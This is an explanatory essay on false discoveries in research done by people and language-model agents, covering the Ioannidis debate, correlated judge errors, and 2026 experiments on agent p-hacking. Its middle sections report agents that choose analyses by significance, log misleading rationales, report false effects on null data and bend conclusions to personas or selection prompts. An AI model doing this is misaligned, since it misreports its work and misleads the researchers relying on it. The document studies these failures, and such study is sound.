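# Telling real findings from plausible ones in research done by people and language models

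## What a false discovery is and how checking changes the rate

A research pipeline is the sequence of steps from a question, through data and analysis, to a reported claim. A person, a fixed piece of software or a language model (a program trained to produce text and code) can do each step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that generate ideas, read the literature, run experiments, draft the manuscript and review it, some of them in a single loop. An agent is a model that works this way, running code and using tools over many steps.

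A false discovery is an untrue claim that the pipeline accepts and reports. It can look just like a success, unlike a code crash or an experiment that never finishes, which wastes time but misleads nobody.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data from the 2017–2018 round of a large American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no link. Both had to stick to choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported a small link, with p = 0.0006 (p is the probability of a result at least this strong if no link exists), while the second reported an effect of practically zero, with p = 0.855.

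Either write-up would pass for a finding if read alone, but the two give opposite answers to the same question, and a reader can't tell from the wording which is right. A finding is real if what it claims is true, and plausible if a competent reader would accept it from the write-up. Most real findings are plausible, so plausibility is a useful filter only if false findings are usually implausible.

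### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the share of accepted findings that are false. Three quantities determine it. The base rate, π, is the share of candidate hypotheses that are true before any test. The false positive rate, f, is the share of false hypotheses that the test lets through as true. Power, s, is the share of true hypotheses that the test detects. False hypotheses make up 1 − π of the total and a fraction f of them get through; true ones make up π and a fraction s of them get through. So:

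False discovery rate = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πs]

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, with power 0.8 and the conventional false positive rate of 0.05. The test would accept 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36% of the findings a reader sees would be false. This is higher than the 5% people often expect because the false positive rate is the share of false hypotheses that are accepted, not the share of accepted findings that are false.

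The table shows variations on the example, and all its numbers are illustrative. Both checks pass 90% of true findings. The "strong check" rejects 80% of false ones, while the "weak check" rejects only 30% because it tends to miss the same errors as whoever produced the findings.

| Situation | True findings accepted | False findings accepted | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone, f = 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
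| Same test, then strong check | 72 | 9 | 11% |
| Same test, then weak check | 72 | 31.5 | 30% |
| Searching raises f to 0.5 | 80 | 450 | 85% |
| Searching, then strong check | 72 | 90 | 56% |

Searching means trying many analyses and keeping one that works. Here, it raises the false discovery rate by more than the strong check lowers it. With the same check, the rate is 11% in one pipeline and 56% in another, so knowing how good a checker is isn't enough to decide how far to trust the findings that pass it.

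The false discovery rate can also be expressed as odds. The ratio of false to true findings is (1 − π)/π × f/s, and each later check multiplies that ratio by its own f/s. This factor is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the strong check and 0.78 for the weak one. If two strong checks make errors independently, their factors multiply and the false discovery rate drops below 3%. If the second check only repeats the first one's judgments, the rate stays at 11%.

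The base rate affects the false discovery rate as much as any property of the test does. In the example, lowering the base rate from 10% to 2% with the same test raises the false discovery rate from 36% to 75%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) shows that most findings are false when the base rate is below about 5.9% at a power of 0.8, or below 12.5% at a power of 0.35. This can happen without any misconduct. It can also limit the benefit of a machine that proposes hypotheses with little effort, since its extra hypotheses may be less likely to be true than the ones a person would have chosen to test.

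### Ioannidis and his critics

This arithmetic became famous through medicine. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates the share of findings that are true, which is one minus the false discovery rate, and adds a term for bias, u. This is the proportion of analyses that should have been negative but are published as findings because someone redefined the outcome, dropped certain patients or reported selectively. Bias raises the false positive rate from f to f + u(1 − f). It raises power in the same way, but when most hypotheses are false, it adds more false positives than true ones. In the worked example, a bias of 0.10 raises the false discovery rate from 36% to 61%.

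The share of positive findings that are true depends heavily on the kind of research. Ioannidis imagined a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten matter. With 60% power, a variant that just crosses p = 0.05 has about a 0.12% chance of being a true association. Positive findings from a well-run, adequately powered randomised trial of a treatment with even odds of working are true about 85% of the time. For exploratory epidemiology with good power and one true relationship for every ten false ones, Ioannidis put the figure at 20%. Small studies, small effects, flexible methods and financial or intellectual stakes all lower the share of findings that are true.

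Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They objected that his calculation treats all significant results alike, so that p = 0.001 counts for no more than p = 0.05, and that even the smallest bias term drastically weakens the evidence. With u = 0.10, no result can multiply the odds in favour of a hypothesis by more than ten. The only designs whose findings Ioannidis rated more likely true than false therefore started with at least even odds. Goodman and Greenland also rejected the claim that findings in "hot" fields are less reliable, arguing that more studies produce more false positives in total but not a higher proportion of them.

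Ioannidis (2007), in the *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the equations work with any threshold, and that even without bias, probably less than half of findings are true for most research outside large trials. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which inputs to use and whether hypotheses should be divided into true and false at all. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* takes up this second criticism.

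Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, directly estimated the rate for clinical trials in leading medical journals. They collected p-values from the trials' abstracts and used a statistical model to estimate that 30% of all the tests behind those journals, published or not, had come out significant. From that share they calculated a maximum false discovery rate of 13%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. For these trials, the result refutes the title of Ioannidis's 2005 paper. It also agrees with his own figure for good trials, so it is no evidence that gene scans or exploratory surveys have equally low false discovery rates. A pipeline that generates hypotheses in bulk is more like a gene scan than a clinical trial.

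Replication is the classic remedy for false discoveries. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, accepted Ioannidis's conclusion and showed how repeating a study raises the share of findings that are true. In the worked example, requiring every finding to survive another study with the same power and threshold leaves 64 true findings and about two false ones, a false discovery rate of 3.4%. In real literatures, findings can replicate much less often than in this example. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of gene–disease associations in which only six of the 166 associations studied three or more times had replicated consistently.

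### When the checker shares the producer's mistakes

The 3.4% figure depends on the original study and its replication going wrong independently. That independence is doubtful when language models do both the study and the check, and several groups have measured how correlated their errors are.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge one another's solutions. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could compute each checker's false positive rate and its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, so this is one of the few studies that measure that rate directly, though for benchmark answers rather than research findings. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked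 its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a further check finds few remaining errors. All the models tested had open weights and are well behind today's best.

Models from different families can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies and architectures. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself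 because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

More recent frontier models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges that picked the better of two responses in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of about 0.21, so they were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

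They were also wrong on the same items 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%. Each judge would then catch only about four in ten of the other's mistakes, which is close to the weak check in the table.

Strong judges are still useful even when they share errors. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of pairs, while a mixed panel of eleven judges was right on 91.5%, even though the panel provided more independent information. But shared errors make unanimous agreement weaker evidence than it appears. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of comparisons showed a significant difference between two systems that disappeared once they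 allowed for the shared errors. Ignoring correlation among checkers can therefore produce false findings.

### Why good writing stops being evidence

Readers have long used the quality of the writing as a rough check on research, because someone who writes clearly about a method has probably understood it, and careless work is often carelessly written. The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly a signal like clear writing indicates sound work. It is the fraction of sound work that shows the signal divided by the fraction of unsound work that does.

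Of the 125 accepted findings, 80 are true and 45 are false. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones come in well-written papers. The likelihood ratio is then 2. A reader who trusts only the well-written papers keeps 64 true findings and 18 false ones, which lowers the false discovery rate from 36% to 22%. This filter is useful and takes the reader no extra work. If a language model then polishes every paper, so that 95% of both groups are well written, the ratio falls to 1 and good writing no longer helps the reader tell true findings from false ones. The reader keeps 76 true findings and about 43 false ones, and the false discovery rate returns to 36%.

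In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) generalise this from prose to anything that makes a result look convincing. Sound work nearly always looks convincing, so the ratio depends mainly on its denominator, the probability that a result looks convincing when there is no real effect. They argue that generative AI raises this probability because its training rewards output that people find plausible. If false results looked convincing as often as true ones, looking convincing would carry no information and the share of true findings would fall to the base rate. In the worked example, 90% of findings would then be false.

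Information theory limits what a reader can learn from a write-up. If information about the truth enters a study only through the primary data, then the write-up is a function of the data and the reader's judgment is a function of the write-up. No step can contain more information about the truth than the step before it. Better figures can preserve information, but they can't add any. A model that grades only the manuscript has the same limit. It may notice a contradiction that a tired referee would miss, but it can't tell whether the data exist. Checking that requires evidence from outside the text, such as a rerun, a log or a new measurement.

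Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the loss of the signal in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 and used word patterns in abstracts to detect help from a language model. They scored the complexity of the writing from sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of model use, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

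For these papers, the ratio described above fell below 1. This result calls for caution because complex writing isn't necessarily good, published findings aren't necessarily true, and researchers who rely on a model may differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the model. The data also predate reasoning models, whose prose may hide weak work better.

### Illusions of understanding

A likelihood ratio describes how much evidence a signal provides, but readers may believe it provides more or less. Messeri and Crockett (2024) address such beliefs about AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles: an Oracle that digests the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for data or human subjects, a Quant that analyses data, and an Arbiter that judges papers. They worry about what happens when scientists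 trust a tool in one of these roles as they would a colleague.

"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" describes three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something better than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are searching all testable hypotheses when they are searching only those that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they think a tool has no standpoint, although it reflects the standpoints of its developers and training data. The paper argues that these illusions hide the growth of scientific monocultures, in which one way of doing research crowds out the others, and that science would "produce more but understand less". On this account, better models would not solve the problem, because people would misplace more trust in a more convincing tool.

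This is an argument, not an experiment, and much of it concerns understanding rather than truth. A field could publish only true findings and still suffer from the illusion of breadth. The argument bears on false discoveries through monoculture. If most labs in a field use the same few models for analysis and review, their mistakes will be correlated. Agreement between labs is then weaker evidence, as is agreement between judges whose mistakes are correlated.

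Later evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and links AI adoption to a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Its data include older kinds of AI as well as language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found something closer to the opposite among users of language models, who cited more books and more recent work and did not favour famous papers.

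In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a community of researchers searching for good combinations of methods. AI that gave everyone the same advice helped only if the problem could be divided cleanly into parts and researchers used the AI in moderation. Otherwise, the community settled too early on mediocre solutions. Advice tailored to each researcher's situation helped in a much wider range of cases. The simulation suggests that the danger may come less from using AI than from everyone getting the same answer from it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports no consensus on the size of the monoculture risk.

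Some researchers have applied the warning to their own work. AI wrote all but one section of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper on a training method for neural networks. The section written by people cites Messeri and Crockett and borrows the term "closure failure" for a manuscript whose wording treats a question as settled before anyone has verified the claims. The team inspected theorem statements and experimental logs by hand, had the AI weaken or remove unsupported claims, and asked readers to look for any that were still too strong.

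### What studies count instead

Measuring a false discovery rate requires knowing which accepted findings are true. Researchers seldom know this outside mathematics and benchmarks with answer keys, so most studies count something easier.

A failure rate is the share of runs or tasks that go wrong, including crashes and dead ends that never become findings. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate and still report many false findings, or the reverse. Peer review is usually judged by the number of errors it catches, but that number measures the checker's performance and is a poor guide to how many errors remain. In the table, a check that catches 80% of false findings leaves a false discovery rate of 11% or 56%, depending on the mix of true and false findings it receives.

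Reproduction rates need more careful reading because people use "reproduction" to mean several things. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data. In the published version, 53.6% of 143 papers reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. Failures of this kind come from coding mistakes, transcription errors and poor records. A false finding with tidy code still reproduces perfectly, and both vitamin D analyses presumably would too.

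Even this modest test is often impossible for agents. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 runnable systems they examined release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed for a rerun.

A result is robust if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), 72% of statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction when reanalyzed.

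Replication, which tests a claim on new evidence, is the check that comes closest to showing whether the claim is true, but it isn't conclusive. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and got a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of them. The figure ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of defining success. They warn that a failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the new study may have missed a real effect or changed something that mattered. A false claim can also replicate, because both studies may share the same flaw.

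When half of a set of findings fail to replicate, the share that are false can therefore be much lower than half. In the worked example, 36% of findings are false. If replications detect 90% of true effects, about 59% of findings will replicate. If true effects are smaller than the original papers reported and replications detect only 60% of them, about 40% of findings will replicate, even though the false discovery rate is still 36%.

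## How trying many analyses produces false findings

In the worked example, searching raised the false discovery rate from 36% to 85%. An analyst searches through specifications, each a complete set of analysis choices: the sample, the variables, the controls, the statistical model and the test. An agent can run a hundred specifications in 15 minutes, and several experiments published in 2026 measured how this affects the findings it reports.

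### Why the p-value stops working

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. This is the conventional false positive rate, and it holds only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) illustrates how an agent breaks this condition. A researcher asks the agent whether a higher minimum wage affects employment. The agent looks at the data, notices a larger change among teenagers than among adults, tests the teenagers and reports the p-value. It may run only one test, make no mistake and describe the test accurately. But it would have tested adults if chance had produced the larger change among them, so a false finding had two chances to appear and the p-value accounts for only one.

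The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises their argument that choices that depend on the data can invalidate a p-value even if the analyst runs a single test. P-hacking is a cruder version of the problem, in which the analyst tries specifications until one comes out significant. Both make false findings more likely, whether or not the analyst means to deceive anyone.

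Even a mild preference for good-looking results can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose an agent reports analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value, and otherwise reports analysis B. If there is no real effect, the agent reports A half the time. The chance that it reports A and that p is at most u is u − u²/2. Dividing by one half gives the chance that p is at most u when A is reported, which is 2u − u². At u = 0.05 this is 0.0975, nearly double the nominal rate.

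The more strongly an agent prefers low p-values when choosing which result to report, the more false positives it reports. An agent that ran k independent tests at the 0.05 threshold and always reported the smallest p-value would have a false positive rate of 1 − 0.95^k, which is 60% for 18 tests and 99% for 90. In practice, specifications run on the same data overlap, so the rate for a given k is lower.

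An agent can select results this way even when its notes describe a more careful process. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, international survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. The prompt was written as if from a think tank that wanted to open a briefing with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support. After the first, it wrote in its log that the others were a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with support for the unemployed because that measure had "the clearest negative estimate", with p = 0.0123. When the researchers reran the agent on random subsets of the countries, it chose this analysis 2.4 times as often as usual on subsets where the analysis gave a p-value of 0.0123 or lower. Such reruns can also be used to correct the p-value.

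A second experiment used data from a classic study of fast-food restaurants before and after a minimum-wage rise. This time the prompt asked the agent for the most statistically compelling analysis it could justify. In about 3,000 reruns on subsets of the restaurants, 98% of the agents had run an analysis before they wrote any reusable script. They chose a given employment measure, or adjustment for restaurant chain, 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Significance wasn't their only guide, since they used one employment measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a smaller p-value. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, so a reviewer who looked only at the final analysis would have found little to object to.

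### Asking for a finding where none exists

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, so that they could measure the false positive rate directly. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, half of them assigned to the programme at random. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months.

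According to the prompt, the team "needs one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent was invited to explore the data and compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants. It had to use a standard regression, but could choose the outcome, date, subgroup and controls. It was also asked to report the estimate and its uncertainty, explain its choice, list the alternatives it had considered and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The prompt contained no request for statistical significance.

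| Model | Usable reports | Main finding had p ≤ 0.05 | Median tests counted in significant reports | Significant reports that opened with no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) | 378 | 35% |

All of those significant findings were false, so the percentages in the third column are false positive rates. A test chosen in advance would have had a rate of 5%. Most of the significant reports also included a correction for the number of tests, but the agent never returned the corrected p-value for its main finding.

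When the researchers took analyses that Luna had chosen in a related simulation and ran them unchanged on fresh data with no effects, 4.1% to 5.9% came out significant. The tests themselves therefore worked, and the error came entirely from using the same data to choose an analysis and to test it.

Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 obvious tests. Even if these were independent, reporting the best of them would produce a significant result only 60% of the time. Luna reached 98%, which required testing subgroups and alternative controls too. Across models, more searching didn't mean more false findings, since Opus counted the most tests but reported significance least often. A long search gives an agent more flukes to choose from, and the models differed in how readily they presented one as their main result.

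These rates are high enough to make significance nearly worthless as evidence. In a further simulation where the effect on employment was real, Luna reported a significant result on every dataset. Suppose 10% of datasets contain a real effect, as in the worked example. If Luna reports significance for all of those and for 98% of the rest, 90% of its significant findings come from datasets with no real effect, the same share as among all the datasets. If Opus also detected every real effect, its share would be 83%.

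Luna behaved the same way on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies, which covered a workplace wellness programme, an information video for working mothers and consumers' ethical choices. They either shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment, so that no effect could exist. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

All four models received the same request for a compelling finding, so the simulation can't show how often they would report false effects if someone asked only whether the programme worked. Asking for a compelling finding is a mild form of the pressure that researchers work under. Despite that pressure, Opus led with a non-significant result in almost half its reports.

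### Opposing beliefs, opposing findings

A user can also push an agent towards a result by telling it what to believe. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents personas by adding short descriptions of a researcher's views to the agents' standing instructions. For the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, one persona described a researcher with pro-immigration views and the other a researcher with anti-immigration views. Agents with either persona received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. No persona included a request for a particular answer.

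The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten specifications per round, and could see the results of earlier rounds. It then picked one of the 100 specifications to report as its finding. The researchers ran 20 agents for each persona on this question and on three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight.

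On the immigration question, 42 human teams had already analysed the same survey data and stated their own views. The pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates differed on average by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population. The estimates from agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas differed in the same direction by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing personas also reached different results on the other three questions.

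Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. The results from the two sides' personas still differed by 0.008, which is 40% of the gap on the real data. This difference can only have come from the agents' choices.

Readers would have had trouble spotting the problem. A different AI model, GPT-5.4, read a structured summary of each analysis and looked for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of 160 analyses, or 86%. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics did the same check on a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them, or 78%. The reviewers often disagreed with one another. Another agent had also repaired errors in the analyses before any review, so the agents' unaided work might have passed less often. Neither GPT-5.4 nor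 the human reviewers could see the 99 specifications that the agent hadn't reported. The pass rates also don't measure how many conclusions were true, and on the immigration question, the pro and anti camps can't both be right about the direction of an effect.

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could split the bias into exploration (which analyses an agent ran) and selection (which one it reported). In round 1 the personas' average estimates were nearly identical. The gap between them widened round by round as the agents tried different analyses, and widened again when each agent picked its final result. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the bias on all four questions.

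The logs contain a clear example of biased exploration. Two agents ran almost the same basic regression and got similar small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent read its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to differences between countries, then added controls for them. Such controls are good practice, but the agent added them only after an unwelcome result.

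Choices like this one affected the overall results. Specifications that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used yearly arrivals more often gave positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. A full log of an agent's analyses would therefore reveal selective reporting more easily than biased exploration. If an agent reports the most favourable of 100 results, anyone with the log can see the other 99. But if the agent stopped trying analyses that were likely to give unwelcome results, the log will over-represent favourable ones.

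### When the verdict moves and the estimates don't

Two other studies found that stating a belief has little effect, while an outright instruction has a large one. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) used the same immigration question and survey. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three prompts. The first prompt was neutral, the second opened by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis.

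The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but had little effect on what they found. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex. The number of runs in which the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. With so few runs, both of these increases could easily be due to chance.

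The instruction to select had a very different effect on Claude Code. Its supporting verdicts rose from 2 out of 20 runs to 18. Across all the models it fitted, the share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Checking only the spread of its estimates would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that an analysis has two layers, one that produces estimates and one that turns them into a verdict, and that someone can steer the verdict without changing the estimates.

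They attribute the flip mainly to missing decision rules, but these can't account for most of the change. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans said in advance what would count as support, for example at least four significant negative results out of six. Under the instruction to select, only 8 of 20 did. Yet 18 of those 20 runs ended in support, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule and at least 6 of the 8 with one. Some of the remaining rules were flexible, and one run introduced its rule only after seeing that 16 of 18 effects pointed the right way. A decision rule helps only if someone sets it before the results come in and holds the agent to it.

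*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), first released in February, reports a similar contrast in a much larger experiment. The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of the open-weight Qwen3. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate, so disagreement couldn't come from answering different questions.

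The five versions of the prompt described the hypothesis as implausible, described it neutrally, described it as plausible, asked for specifications that supported it within normal practice, or openly encouraged p-hacking. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. The share of runs that reported support for the hypothesis was higher with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than with the one that called the hypothesis implausible, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question.

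An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected about a third of them for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but didn't remove them, even though the auditor, unlike the reviewers in the persona experiment, could see which analyses each run had tried.

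According to Miao and colleagues' summary of *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026), explicit prompting could push the agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or directional framing produced only modest shifts. This agrees with Bertran's and Alizadeh's results and leaves the persona experiment as the exception.

### Why the experiments disagree

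The wording of the prompts can't explain the exception. Miao's persona prompts, like Alizadeh's second prompt, stated a belief and made no request. The studies also differed in their models, how long the agents searched and what the researchers counted. To separate some of these differences, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of the persona experiment with the same prompts and different models. The table gives the gap between the two personas in z-statistics where the studies report it. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are statistically significant. A negative gap means the personas disagreed in the direction of their beliefs.

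| Experiment | Model | Search | Effect of a stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 specifications, one reported | Gap of −5.7 |
| Repeat by Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | Gap of −4.5 |
| Repeat by Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Same | Gap of +0.4 |
| Repeat by Gunsilius and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna | Same | Gap of +0.2 |
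| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Agent decided; about 53 and 18 models per neutral run | No detectable change in average estimate |
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Agent decided; one main estimate | Modest change in share declaring support |

The original result held up in a repeat with the same model, Sonnet 4.6. In the repeat, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects that suited their persona. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent on either side did. The repeat used a corrected data file because the published one assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but the error made little difference. The search covered 100 specifications each time, so a search of that length isn't enough to produce the gap between the two sides' results, which also depends on the model.

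The age of the model doesn't fully explain the effect either, because a stated belief changed the results only a little in Bertran's experiment, whose models were no newer than Sonnet 4.6. That experiment fixed the quantity to estimate, but this doesn't explain the small effect, because Miao and colleagues also fixed it and the gap remained. The length of the search might explain it. In the persona experiment, the two sides' results were nearly identical after the first ten specifications and diverged only as the rounds went on. Bertran's agents didn't work through a similar series of rounds, so their results may resemble the early part of that experiment. The most likely explanation is that a belief distorts the result when a susceptible model searches for a long time and then has to pick one finding. None of these studies tested this directly by varying the model and the length of the search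 together.

Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every statistical model an agent fitted, so they would have missed an agent that ran a balanced set of analyses and then reported a favourable one. They would have detected bias in which analyses an agent ran, because that shifts the average, but they found none.

Newer models that resist personas can still select on significance. Luna ignored its assigned beliefs in the repeat, yet reported false effects in 97 of 99 null datasets when asked for a compelling finding. Good behaviour on one task also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. In the restaurant experiment, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of reruns, and its choice of analysis didn't depend on significance, but its rate of false findings on the simulated trials was still 74%.

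A single test of p-hacking therefore does not reliably predict how a newer model will behave, or how the same model will behave on a different task. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a paper by Queen and Zou that found that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months. The persona effect was reported in July 2026, and by November newer models no longer showed it.

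### How human teams compare

People also reach different answers from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. As Bertran and colleagues recount, 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds.

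Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test the immigration hypothesis that later studies gave to agents. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers coded the teams' choices in detail, but according to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. Much of it may come from small decisions that people don't think to record. Agents leave a record of such decisions, so their choices are easier to study than a person's.

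Human teams' verdicts don't always match their estimates either. In Breznau's study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. Overall, though, the teams declared the hypothesis supported about as often as agents with a neutral prompt did. Alizadeh and colleagues count 8 of 72 human teams (11%) that did so, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 15% of Codex's.

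The evidence on whether researchers' beliefs affect their results is about as mixed as the evidence on personas. The original analyses of both many-team studies found little connection between researchers' prior beliefs and the results they reported. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration study and found that teams' results leaned towards their views on immigration policy. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the most anti-immigration third of teams with the middle third. The average estimates were −0.013 and −0.001 standard deviations respectively, and two of 24 teams in each group declared support for the hypothesis. Beliefs seem to shift researchers' estimates slightly, with no visible effect on their verdicts.

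The z-statistics of pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by only 0.6, while those of the Sonnet 4.6 personas differed by 5.7 in the original experiment. The agents' estimates were no further apart than the humans' but appeared far more certain, so a reader who judged by statistical significance would have seen a sharper conflict between the agents than between the people.

These studies can't show whether people or agents produce more false findings. The many-team studies measure disagreement, not error, because the true effect of immigration on welfare attitudes is unknown. The null-data simulations measure error, but no human team analyzed those datasets with the same request for a compelling finding. A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in effort. A sample of the human teams fitted about 16 models each, while Claude Code averaged 53 on the same task. A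 100-specification run in the persona experiment cost $1.68.

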